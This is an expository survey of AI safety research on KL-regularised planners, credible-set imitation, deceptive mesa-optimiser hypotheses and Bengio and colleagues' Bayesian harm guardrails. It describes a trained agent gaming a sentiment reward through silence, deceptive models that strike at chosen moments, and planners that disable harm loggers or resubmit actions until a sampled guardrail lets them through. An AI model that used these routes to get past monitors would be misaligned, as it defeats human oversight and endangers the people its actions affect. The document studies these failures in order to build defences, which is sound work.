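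Because of this last property, KL divergence is a fairly cautious measure. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares it with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 0.01 on that distance would let a planner move 1% of its probability to an action that the base policy never takes.

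A KL budget can still let a rare event become much more likely. With a budget of 1 nat, an event with a probability of one in a million under the base policy can reach a probability of about 9.5%. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a result by Huang and co-authors that the χ² divergence gives guarantees that KL cannot. A χ² budget of 1 would keep the same event at or below about 0.1%.

Another problem is that the base policy only approximates the trusted person. Training keeps the divergence from the person to the base policy small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the planner to the base policy small, but neither limits the divergence from the planner to the person. Suppose the operator never sets 9 bar and the base policy gives it a probability of 0.01. The divergence from the operator to the base policy is then only 0.01 nats. A planner that copies the base policy exactly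 incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the operator is infinite because it sometimes sets 9 bar.

### Why more data does not close the gap

Cohen and colleagues prove that, in novel situations, more data need not shrink that 0.01 to zero, even for an ideal learner. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which averages over all computable models, weighted by the same program-length prior as in Bengio's proposal. Trusted humans choose the first actions, and the imitator then predicts how they would continue. The planner maximises a utility U, such as the total reward up to some final step.

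Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any value below the best that the planner could expect from this point on. Then some policy π has an expected value above v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < [ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) ] × ln 2

Here ξ is the Bayesian imitator, h is the history so far, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the item in parentheses. The constant d covers standard code such as a search routine and Bayes' rule. The last K term is technical. A program that searches for a good policy needs the number in parentheses to know when to stop, and one can choose v to keep that number simple. The published statement divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser limit, but the proof supports the version above.

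The proof goes as follows.

1. For any model ν of the trusted person, write a twisted copy. It makes the same predictions as ν until E happens, and from then on it predicts that the person will act as a reward maximiser.
2. The twisted copy's program is at most Δ bits longer, where Δ is the sum in square brackets. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
3. Until E happens, data cannot change this ratio, for the same reason as with the doomed copies in Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem.
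4. Across all models, the twisted copies hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the posterior when E happens. The imitator thus gives every future sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward maximiser gives it, and the divergence cannot exceed Δ × ln 2.

When an imitator averages over models, a planner can exploit the same fixed ratio that, in the precedent theorem, protected an agent assuming the worst case. The bound does not depend on how well the trusted humans behaved, how long the imitator watched them, or how many steps remain.

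If Δ is 30 bits, the reward maximiser's total penalty for the rest of the run is at most 20.8 nats, because it incurs the penalty only once. Suppose the imitator gives a weight of 0.999 to "the operator carries on as usual" and 0.001 to "the operator opens every valve from the first day below −20 °C". On the first such day, opening every valve incurs a penalty of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. The imitator then updates as if the operator had taken this action, which raises the second model's weight to 1, so opening the valves again the next day adds no penalty.

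A patient planner can also imitate the base policy, keeping its budget until something simple and new happens. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching step 10^100 is a simple event even after a vast amount of data, because the number takes only a few characters to write. They see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

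The theorem does not show that high reward is harmful. That requires a separate assumption, for example that the surest way to get maximal reward is to seize control of the reward signal. No one can run Solomonoff induction, but Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that if it fails, people should be wary of systems that approach it.

### A teacher that says nothing

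To see whether a real model has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, wrote the student's side and also served as the agent's base policy. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent's network kept the total divergence within a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

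With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also replied with silence, and each empty reply earned 0.5 because the scoring program rated it as neutral. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. Both changes used a lot of the budget at first and very little afterwards. With 10 nats, the teacher could not guarantee silence, but it still used almost its whole budget to move towards it.

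GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the transcript from the first policy in each pair.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base policy | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base policy | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a friendly student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model of them. However, this is their judgment, and they did not measure how often such conversations occur in the training data.

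They also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total divergence budgets, which halved the divergence available per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per token could therefore miss the problem, because the total determines whether the agent can switch to empty replies.

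The experiment had only three runs at each budget, after the exclusion of one 10-nat run that had earned little reward. It supports the claim that a planner can redirect a predictive model to simple behaviour by using some of its budget once, but it does not test the role of unprecedented events. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that silence was simple for reasons other than being optimal, whereas their theoretical argument needs behaviour to be simple because it is optimal.

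Later experiments have found other weaknesses in the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) took a mathematics model just before further training would make it worse, and continued training with a penalty for moving away from that point. Ordinary penalties failed to prevent over-optimisation, while a very strong one discouraged all changes alike. *ARMOR* attributes the failure to this form of KL's tendency to concentrate on a few behaviours, so the result does not directly support the theorem. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the penalty helped with an ordinary learned reward but hurt with a deliberately pessimistic one.

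### Using the lowest credible probability

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The new principle uses a rule that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed for the imitating agent in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

This agent uses the mentor's past actions to update its weights on models of the mentor. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a model in the credible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The agent then takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible model assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the agent defers to the mentor with the remaining probability.

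Here are two models of the waterworks operator, with weights of 0.90 and 0.10. Both are credible if α is 0.05.

| Pressure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Posterior average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bar | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 6 bar | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 9 bar | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |

The minimum probabilities add up to 0.80, so the agent defers with probability 0.20. If model 1 is true, the operator never chooses 9 bar when asked, and 9 bar never happens. The overall probability of 6 bar is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.12, which is 1.2 times the operator's own probability of choosing it. In general, if the agent defers with probability θ and the true model is credible, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as probable as it would be if the mentor were in charge.

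The same minimum can serve as the base policy for a reward-seeking planner. Always choosing 9 bar has a divergence of ln 50, or 3.9 nats, from the average, but an infinite divergence from the minimum. While the true model is credible, the minimum never exceeds the mentor's real probability for any action. Lowering the base probabilities cannot reduce the divergence, so a planner within a given divergence of the minimum is also within that divergence of the mentor. The true model stays credible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

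This guarantee holds far from the data too. The credible models tend to disagree there, which lowers the minimum probabilities and leaves more decisions to the mentor. In an extreme case, every action has a minimum of zero, so the planner must be allowed not to act. The mentor models only have to predict the operator, and may contain no information about how the pipes would behave at 9 bar.

The mentor must still be very reliable. If a mentor makes a fatal mistake once in a million runs, a planner within 1 nat of that mentor could make the mistake in about 9.5% of runs. The guarantee is much stronger for actions the mentor would never take. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit a superhuman planner.

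### Rare events and the number of questions

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the probability of a bad event over a whole run of their imitator. Let p be the probability that the event would happen within t steps if the mentor chose every action. With the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens while the true model stays credible throughout is at most

t²s / [ ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/p)^(1/3)/3) ]³

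where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³ and A is the number of actions. The theorem assumes realizability, which here means that the mentor's true policy is among the models. It also assumes that neither the world nor the mentor reacts differently depending on who chose an action.

The quantity s also limits how often the agent defers. The expected sum of the cubed deferral probabilities, over an unlimited number of steps, is at most s. This limit matters because each step can raise the probability of a sequence of events by a factor of at most 1 + θ, so frequent deferrals would weaken the guarantee.

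The bound on rare events tends to zero as p, the event's probability under the mentor, does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0005, s is about 3.9 × 10¹³. For the bound to stay below 1% over a thousand steps, p would have to be smaller than about 10 to the power of −6.8 million. If p is one in a billion, the bound is far above one and therefore useless. The theorem is useful mainly for events that the mentor would never cause, where p and the bound are both zero. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think tighter bounds may be possible.

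Their simulation went much better than one would expect from the formula. The mentor was a travel agency employee who chose restaurant features for three fussy clients. A client quit if the recommendations became more than 100 times as probable under some other set of tastes as under the client's own, or if a feature the client always demanded was missing. The imitator had 531,441 models of the employee and used α = 10⁻¹⁴, which makes s about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if the models start with equal weights. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. But the true model was among the imitator's models, and no planner was searching for weak points.

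### Deceptive hypotheses

A list of all programs includes some that are planners. Such a program might predict the mentor correctly for years, gain weight in the average, and then make a false prediction when acting on it would do the most damage. AI safety researchers call such a learned planner a *mesa-optimiser*, and preventing its goals from taking over is part of *inner alignment*.

In the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, michaelcohen (2021) answers this problem with the minimum rule. Under this rule, a deceptive model can lower the probability of an action but cannot raise it above the probability the true model assigns. Its false prediction therefore creates disagreement among the models, which makes a question to the mentor more likely, and the mentor's answer counts as evidence against the deceptive model.

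The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the number of questions might be unmanageable. In his example, there are N models of the mentor, only one of them true, and N dangerous decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one false model predicts something other than the correct action. All the decisions look alike to the agent, so it has to ask the mentor every time. The number of questions grows as one over the prior weight of the true model, and Christiano thought this weight might be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a human mentor.

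Cohen accepted the example but considered it unrealistic. Most false models are not deceptive and would fail quickly, perhaps at the first paragraph the mentor writes. After that, the number of questions should depend on how much weight deceptive models have compared with honest ones.

Kosoy sketched an algorithm with this property for a choice between two actions. If the total weight of deceptive models is at most ε and the true model has weight at least δ, the agent asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, that is fewer than 20. Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for mentors who always act predictably, but he gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At 2¹⁰⁰, the agent would need about 10³⁰ questions.

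Much of the disagreement therefore concerns whether honest models are simpler than deceptive ones. Cohen argued that they probably are, since a deceptive model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano answered that part of a program can be more complicated to write down than the whole, because a short program might derive a long, accurate model of the mentor, perhaps using a better prior than the one the designers wrote. He would not be surprised if the honest version of a trillion-bit model needed 100 extra bits. Neither had a proof. The question still matters under the minimum rule, because the answer determines how much of the mentor's time the rule takes.

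Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when deceptive models would strike. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same especially valuable moments, so that one answer would expose many at once. Christiano thought a competent deceptive model would avoid moments when other models made a question likely.

Another commenter, Koen Holtman, showed how the safeguard fails if α is too large. With ten billion equally weighted models and α = 10⁻⁴, the credible set contains only about 10,000 models, and the true one is probably not among them. If those in the set are all deceptive, they can make the same false prediction without triggering a question. An α of 10⁻¹¹ keeps every model in the set. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee holds only if α is below the true model's weight, but a smaller α also permits many more questions.

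Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", at first objected that the approach assumed the problem away. He withdrew the objection after discussion but still held that most of the danger lies in how real training differs from Bayesian updating. Developers usually train one neural network by gradual adjustment, so there are no rival models whose predictions could expose a false one. Training several networks may not help if they share the same errors. Kosoy replied that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, so solving it there is progress. He also suggested training from varied starting points to obtain several plausible models. Cohen claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning, and accepted Kosoy's point that the method does not cover a hypothesis that does harm through the physical side effects of running it on a computer.

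*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, including versions by Christiano and by Hubinger and co-authors, and concludes that they are flawed. This is compatible with the theorem about KL penalties, because an imitator that merely acts on its predictions may seldom produce simple behaviour that the mentor would never show, while a reward-seeking planner has a reason to look for it.

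### Approximations with a few models

Cohen and colleagues could not test the pessimistic base policy on a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently. They suggest that a group of separately trained models may be a step toward such an approximation. Where a catastrophe is possible, they would want a strong argument that the group covers every relevant part of the posterior.

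*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a practical rule for such a group. The system draws an output from the average of k models. It accepts that output with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the mean of all k probabilities. If the system accepts no output within R rounds, it abstains. Setting both s and R to 1 gives the minimum rule for the k models. With these settings and the two models of the operator, the system chooses 5 bar with probability 0.70, chooses 6 bar with probability 0.10, and abstains with probability 0.20. With three rounds, the probability of abstaining falls to 0.008 and the probability of 6 bar rises to 0.124, but the system still never chooses 9 bar.

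This rule needs no prior, but someone has to choose s, the number of models assumed to be safe. If all the models make the same mistake about an unfamiliar situation, they agree, and the system acts on the mistake.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the rule so that the system abstains less often. In one version, if no output has passed, the system returns a rejected output with probability one half. With one round and the two models of the operator, it would choose 9 bar with probability 0.05, even though one model gives that action zero probability. Three rounds reduce this to 0.0005, but 9 bar is no longer ruled out.

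## Bengio and co-authors' bound on the probability of harm

The minimum rule for imitators uses the lowest probability that any credible model of the mentor assigns to an action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues apply the same caution to world models, using a guardrail that evaluates each proposed action by the highest probability of harm under any credible model. The planner may therefore propose actions that no mentor has ever taken.

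In a paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Bengio and colleagues prove one bound for independent data and two for data of any kind. All three assume the *Bayesian oracle* of the paper's title, which computes the posterior and every model's harm probability exactly.

Let i be a world model, i* the true one, P(i | D) the weight of model i given the data D, and h_i(x) the probability under model i that action x leads to harm. One way to calculate h_i(x) is to multiply the probability of each state that might follow the action by the probability that the state counts as harmful, then add up the results. Both the predicted outcomes and what counts as harm can vary between models, so developers do not have to write down a complete safety rule. They still need a source of data about harm, whose design Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

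### Independent data

Suppose that every observation comes independently from the same fixed distribution. The theorem for this case assumes that the list of models is finite or countable, that the true model has a positive prior weight, and that no two models assign the same probabilities to the observations. The weight of the true model then tends to 1 with probability 1. (If the true model is missing, the weights can swing between false models forever.)

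The proof uses Joseph Doob's theorem that if the true model is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges to it with probability 1. Suppose the posterior failed to converge half the time under a model with a prior weight of 0.01. The overall probability of failure would then be at least 0.005, which contradicts the theorem. So the posterior must converge to the truth with probability 1 under every model with positive prior weight. The argument does not extend to uncountable sets of models.

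It follows that from some time N onwards, the true model has the highest weight. For a proposed action x, let c be the model with the largest product P(c | D) × h_c(x). After time N,

P(i* | D) h_c(x) ≥ P(c | D) h_c(x) ≥ P(i* | D) h_i*(x)

The left inequality holds because the true model has the highest posterior weight, and the right one because c has the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. Dividing by P(i* | D) gives h_c(x) ≥ h_i*(x). The guardrail can therefore use the harm probability under c as an upper bound on the harm probability under the true model.

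Models A, B and C have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.80, so their products are 0.0090, 0.0045 and 0.0080. A has the largest product, so the estimate of harm is A's harm probability, 0.01. This is lower than the posterior average of 0.0215, even though the rule is meant to be cautious. The estimate is exactly right if A is true, but if C is true, time N has not yet come and the estimate is too low by a factor of 80. The estimate is also unstable, since moving just 0.002 of weight from A to C would make C's product the largest and raise the estimate to 0.80.

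The theorem guarantees that N exists but gives no value for it, and we cannot tell from the data whether it has passed. Bengio and colleagues point out that the logarithm of the ratio of the true model's weight to a rival's grows on average by a fixed amount per observation, the KL divergence between their predictions. Suppose C is true and predicts a pressure alarm on 2% of days, while A predicts one on 1% of days. The divergence is then about 0.0039 nats per day. C starts with a ninetieth of A's weight, so it needs about 1,150 more days on average to match A's weight.

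The assumption that all models make different predictions matters most for a planner. If the data come only from days at 5 bar or less, the mild and severe pipe models assign the same probabilities to every observation, so the theorem's assumption rules out listing both. If designers list both, the models' combined weight will tend to 1, but the ratio between their weights will stay at its prior value. With a ratio of 99 to 1 in favour of the mild model, the products of weight and harm probability at 9 bar are 0.0099 for the mild model and 0.0080 for the severe one. The estimate of harm then stays at 0.01, even if the severe model is true. It would be 0.80 if the severe model's share were above about 0.012.

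Untried actions pose another problem. A model here is a probability distribution over complete observations, which include the action taken, so it determines an action's result only if it gives that action a positive probability. The theorem can therefore cover 9 bar only if the process that produced the data sometimes sets the pressure to 9 bar, which is the experiment the town wanted to avoid.

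### A floor under the weight of the truth

Data from a working system are rarely independent, because what the planner learns affects what it does next. In this setting, Bengio and colleagues also allow models that make identical predictions. Without independence, the true model may never get the highest weight, but its weight is still unlikely to fall very far. Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem relied on this fact, which has a short proof.

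Let W be the inverse of the true model's weight, 1/P(i* | D). Write p_i(z) for the probability that model i gives to the next observation z. After z arrives, Bayes' rule gives

new W = Σ P(j | D) p_j(z) / [ P(i* | D) p_i*(z) ]

where the sum includes every model j. To find the expected value of the new W, multiply by the real probability of z, which is p_i*(z), and add up over all z. The factor p_i*(z) cancels. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, and so do the weights, so what remains is at most 1/P(i* | D), the old W. It can be less, because the calculation leaves out any observation that the true model rules out.

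For example, suppose the true model and one rival each have a weight of 0.5, and an alarm has probability 0.2 under the true model and 0.6 under the rival. An alarm lowers the true model's weight to 0.25, so W rises from 2 to 4. A day without an alarm raises the weight to 0.667, so W falls to 1.5. The expected value of W is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2, the same as its starting value.

By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that does not grow in expectation reaches k times its starting value with probability at most 1/k. If the quantity were a price and this bound failed, someone could profit on average by buying at the start and selling as soon as the price had risen k-fold. W starts at 1/P(i*), where P(i*) is the true model's prior weight. Setting k = 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, W never rises above 1/(δP(i*)), so the true model's posterior weight never falls below δP(i*),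 however long the system runs.

With equal priors of 1/3 and δ = 0.05, this floor is 0.0167. Model C's weight of 0.01 is below it. If C is the true model, the waterworks has one of the misleading records, which occur at most 5% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues also show that the lower bound on the true model's posterior weight can't be raised in general. In their example, the first observation is a 1 with probability δ under the true model and with certainty under a rival model, and the two models agree about everything afterwards. If the true model's prior weight is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, observing a 1 reduces its weight to about 0.0005, and later observations don't change it.

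### From the floor to a bound on harm

The simplest way to use the floor is to multiply and divide the true harm probability by the true model's weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, that weight is at least δP(i*), so

h_i*(x) ≤ P(i* | D) h_i*(x) / (δP(i*)) ≤ max over i of P(i | D) h_i(x) / (δP(i*))

Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound. In the example, the largest product is 0.0090, and dividing it by 0.0167 gives 0.54. The division makes the bound useless for longer lists. If the true model had a prior weight of 0.01 and the largest product stayed the same, the bound would be 18, and a probability can never exceed 1 anyway.

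The stronger bound uses the credible set from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which includes the model ranked n by weight if

P(iₙ | D) ≥ α × [ P(i₁ | D) + … + P(iₙ | D) ]

The sum in brackets is never more than 1, so the set includes every model with a weight of at least α. Now choose α < δP(i*). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight never falls below δP(i*), so the true model is always in the set. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least as high as the true one:

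h_i*(x) ≤ max over i in the credible set of h_i(x)

For the waterworks, α = 0.005 satisfies the condition, because it is below 0.0167. Model C has a weight of 0.01, which is more than 0.005 times the total of 1, so it stays in the set and the bound is 0.80. An α of 0.016 also satisfies the condition but excludes C, so the bound is 0.05. The table compares all the rules at a threshold of 0.06.

| Rule | Harm estimate | Decision | Guarantee |
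|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.0215 | allow | none |
| Largest product | 0.01 | allow | after enough independent data |
| Weak bound, δ = 0.05 | 0.54 | block | 95% |
| Credible set, α = 0.016 | 0.05 | allow | 95% |
| Credible set, α = 0.005 | 0.80 | block | 98.5% |

The last row has a stronger guarantee than 95% because an α of 0.005 meets the condition for every δ above 0.015. Raising the confidence from 95% to 98.5% increases the estimate from 0.05 to 0.80 and reverses the decision. At equal confidence, the credible set still gives a smaller estimate than the weak bound, 0.05 instead of 0.54 at 95% and 0.80 instead of 1.8 at 98.5%.

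For any α, the credible set is finite, because each further member must multiply the running total of weight by at least 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.005 and a top weight of 0.90, the set can have at most 22 members, even if the full list is infinite.

### Choosing α without knowing the truth

The condition α < δP(i*) depends on P(i*), the prior weight of the true model, which nobody knows unless all the priors are equal. Cohen et al., who had the same problem with models of a mentor, recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below an estimate of that weight. If the estimate is too high, the guarantee fails without any sign in the data.

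*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing each model's posterior weight with its own prior weight. A model stays in the set as long as its prior weight divided by its posterior weight is below 1/δ. For the true model, this ratio is W multiplied by a constant, so Ville's inequality applies and the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The method doesn't require an estimate of P(i*), and a bad prior makes the set larger without invalidating it. In the three-model example, the ratios are 0.37 for A, 3.7 for B and 33 for C. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 20, so C is removed and the bound on harm is 0.05.

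*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes a related set that does not need a posterior. A learner predicts each observation before it arrives. The set includes every model whose likelihood for the whole record is at least δ times the probability that the learner's predictions gave it. Suppose the learner's predictions gave the year of gauge readings a probability of 0.03. C gave them 0.001, a thirtieth as much, so this set excludes C too. Better predictions make the set smaller.

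Both methods work well for short lists of models, but they would be very cautious with a list of all computer programs. A model that has made the same predictions as the true model so far has the same ratio, so it stays in the set whenever the true model does, however far-fetched it is. For every untried action, the list includes such a model that predicts harm, so the guardrail would block every untried action. The condition on α avoids this by letting a low prior weight count against a model, which is also why the condition depends on the unknown P(i*).

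### A planner that searches widely

If the true model is in the credible set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one for every possible action, at every time step. Even a planner that examines a billion actions then cannot find one whose harm probability the guardrail underestimates. Whether the true model is in the set depends on the prior and the record, not on the proposed action, so a single δ covers all actions. If each action had its own separate bound, a simple way to get the same overall confidence for a billion actions would be to let each bound fail with probability at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

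The posterior average lacks this protection. Suppose the planner looks for actions that only model C predicts could cause harm. C has a weight of 0.01, so the average probability of harm for such an action is at most 0.01, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.06 allows it even if C predicts that harm is certain. Some of the highest-scoring actions may be of this kind.

*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026), a method for language-model agents that run commands on databases and servers, works without a joint guarantee. It considers several candidate causal graphs, which are diagrams of which variables influence which. For each graph, it uses past logs to calculate a lower confidence limit on the benefit of the proposed action, and it executes the action only if every limit is above a threshold. If the true graph is among the candidates, a harmful action passes with a probability of at most, say, 5%. Adding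 more graphs does not weaken this guarantee, because the action still has to pass under the true graph.

But the guarantee covers one action at a time, so some harmful actions may pass if a planner submits enough of them. Rovai also assumes that the logs contain cases with and without the action under comparable conditions, which excludes an untried action like 9 bar. In 1,890 simulated cases, the system never executed a harmful action. However, each case had only one candidate graph, so the experiment did not test the worst case over several graphs.

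The planner influences the credible set indirectly, because its actions produce the later data. This causes no problem if the planner chooses its actions based only on the record. The probability of each choice is then the same under every model, so it cancels in Bayes' rule.

The planner is a bigger problem when it has information that the guardrail lacks. Suppose a valve is weak on one day in a hundred, and the planner can see which days those are. A model that puts the risk of opening the valve at 0.01 is correct for a randomly chosen day, but if the planner opens it only on weak days, harm is certain. The bound would still hold if the list included a model that treats the planner's proposal as evidence about the valve, because that model would be the true one. Designers could easily leave it out, since it requires them to model the planner as well as the waterworks.

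### The price in over-caution

A wide search will mostly produce actions far from the data, and the guardrail will block many of them whether or not they are harmful. This blocking follows from the same mathematics as the safety guarantee when nobody has tried the actions before.

Let the severe pipe model have prior weight p and the mild one prior weight m. To protect the town if the severe model is true, α has to be below δp. If the mild model is true, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δm. As long as nobody tries 9 bar, the severe model's weight is always p/m times the mild model's, so it never falls below δp, which is above α. The severe model then remains credible forever, and 9 bar remains blocked. With δ = 0.05, an α small enough to protect the town if the severe model is true therefore has at least a 95% probability of blocking 9 bar forever if the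 severe model is false.

Suppose p is 0.10, m is 0.90 and α is 0.004. If the days are independent, three harmless days at 9 bar would be enough to remove the severe model from the credible set, but the guardrail prevents the first such day.

A more complicated true world has a lower prior weight and requires a smaller α, which enlarges the credible set and forces the guardrail to account for more elaborate false alarms. For example, if the program for the true world has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ = 0.05, α has to be below about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. Even after the true model has reached a weight of one half, the credible set contains every modified copy that predicts harm from some new kind of action and takes up to about 103 extra bits to specify, the length of 13 characters of plain text.

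Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as their first open problem. They note that some simple models may wrongly predict harm however large the dataset becomes, and in their own simulation a guardrail with a small α rejected almost every action. As a remedy, they suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, as with Cohen and Hutter's agent. For the pipes, this means an operator has to take responsibility for the first three days at 9 bar.

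Rovai's system also calls for a controlled experiment when the logs are not enough to determine what an action does, provided the action is reversible and uses few resources. It decides again after the experiment. If the action is irreversible, the system abstains.

How cautious the guardrail is also depends on the time period covered by the definition of harm. Ebtekar and Cohen explain that, for a learner with a prior over all programs, confidence that nothing bad will *ever* happen can grow more slowly than any computable function. Confidence about the near future typically becomes high much earlier. A guardrail that estimates the probability of a burst main within the next week should therefore allow more actions than one that estimates the probability of a burst at any later time, but it would miss an action that slowly corrodes the pipes.

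Finally, a fixed threshold ignores the harm that a refusal can cause. Suppose that during a fire, raising the pressure to 9 bar has a 0.10 probability of causing serious harm, while staying at 5 bar has a probability of 0.30 because the fire may spread. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.06 blocks the increase, even though it is the safer choice. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues propose comparing the two risks. Their later guardrail calculates the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), for acting and for abstaining, and blocks the action only if the value for acting exceeds the value for abstaining by more than a set limit. Here the log-odds are −2.20 for acting and −0.85 for abstaining, so the action passes.

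However, that guardrail estimates harm with the posterior average instead of the worst case. This reduces over-caution, but a planner could again find actions that only a low-weight model predicts to be harmful.

### When the record of harm is wrong

The bound assumes that the data come from the true model, including any data about harm. In practice, a sensor or a person records whether harm occurred, and the record can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare an *honest* model, in which the harm variable equals 1 when harm has occurred, with a *record* model, in which it equals 1 when the log shows harm. The two models make the same predictions as long as the log is accurate, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value however many accurate records accumulate.

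Suppose the planner finds a pump setting that reaches 9 bar and also disables the burst logger. Under the record model, the probability of harm is 0, because no burst will be logged. Under the honest model, it is 0.80 if the pipes are weak. A guardrail that uses the posterior average would weight these numbers by the designer's priors. The credible-set guardrail blocks the action if both models are in the set. The probability that both stay there until the first logging failure approaches 1 as α approaches 0. If the honest model also counts tampering with the logger as a harm in itself, the guardrail can block the first act of tampering even when the pipes are sound.

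This protection can disappear after a single lapse. Once the logger fails, the data come from the record model and count as evidence against the honest model. Each day at 9 bar with an empty log has probability 1 under the record model and 0.20 under the honest model. If the two start with equal weights and α is 0.005, the honest model drops out of the credible set after four such days. The guardrail then allows the setting, although the main may have burst every day. An accidental logger failure would have the same effect on the weights.

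The theorem remains correct in this case, but it bounds the harm variable in the process that generates the data, and after the failure that variable describes the log rather than real harm. To make the guarantee cover real harm, designers need records that the planner cannot influence, or inspections frequent enough to catch a fault within a few days.

### Searching for the cautious model

All these results assume access to the oracle. A co-author who introduced Bengio and colleagues' paper on a forum expected most readers to object that obtaining the oracle is the hard part, and agreed. The co-author described the aim as a safety case that involves proofs, which is weaker than a formal proof of safety.

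Several of the paper's open problems concern what happens without an exact oracle. One is how to estimate the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues hope to do by training neural networks. They argue that more computing power would bring these estimates closer to the exact posterior without requiring more data, so safety might improve as AI becomes more powerful. More computing power would help with errors of calculation, but it would not settle the question of 9 bar, which even the exact posterior leaves open.

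Another problem is finding the most pessimistic credible model quickly enough to judge each action at run time. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling models at random with a gradually falling "temperature", a standard optimisation method that increasingly favours high-scoring candidates. They acknowledge that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. Overlooking a model with a weight of 0.01 has little effect on an estimated average, but the worst case may depend entirely on that model.

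If the guardrail draws 300 models from the posterior and uses the highest harm probability among them, it misses model C with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If it draws a new sample for every proposal, a planner that keeps resubmitting the same action has about an even chance of getting it through within 14 attempts. Keeping the same sample for all proposals would prevent this, but if C is missing from that sample, the planner can use every action to which only C assigns a high probability of harm. Neither way of sampling keeps the exact bound's advantage of covering all actions at once.

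### Partial models and harm in ordinary language

A complete model of everything in the data may be too large to use in these calculations. Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that need only partial explanations, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, such as "old iron pipes burst above 8 bar". Such bounds might also remove the need for a single model that is correct about everything. But Bayes' rule weighs a model by the probability it gives to all the data, and the story about pipes gives no probability to the electricity bills or the weather. Using it would require a way to weigh it against stories about other parts of the waterworks, and the paper does not offer a theorem for this.

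The safety specification raises a similar problem if people write it in ordinary language. A rule like "do not endanger the public" has to become a variable with a probability. Bengio and colleagues think labelling enough examples by hand is impractical, so they propose that the system learn to translate such sentences into formal variables and keep a probability distribution over the possible translations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a related guardrail, which raises a warning if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals.

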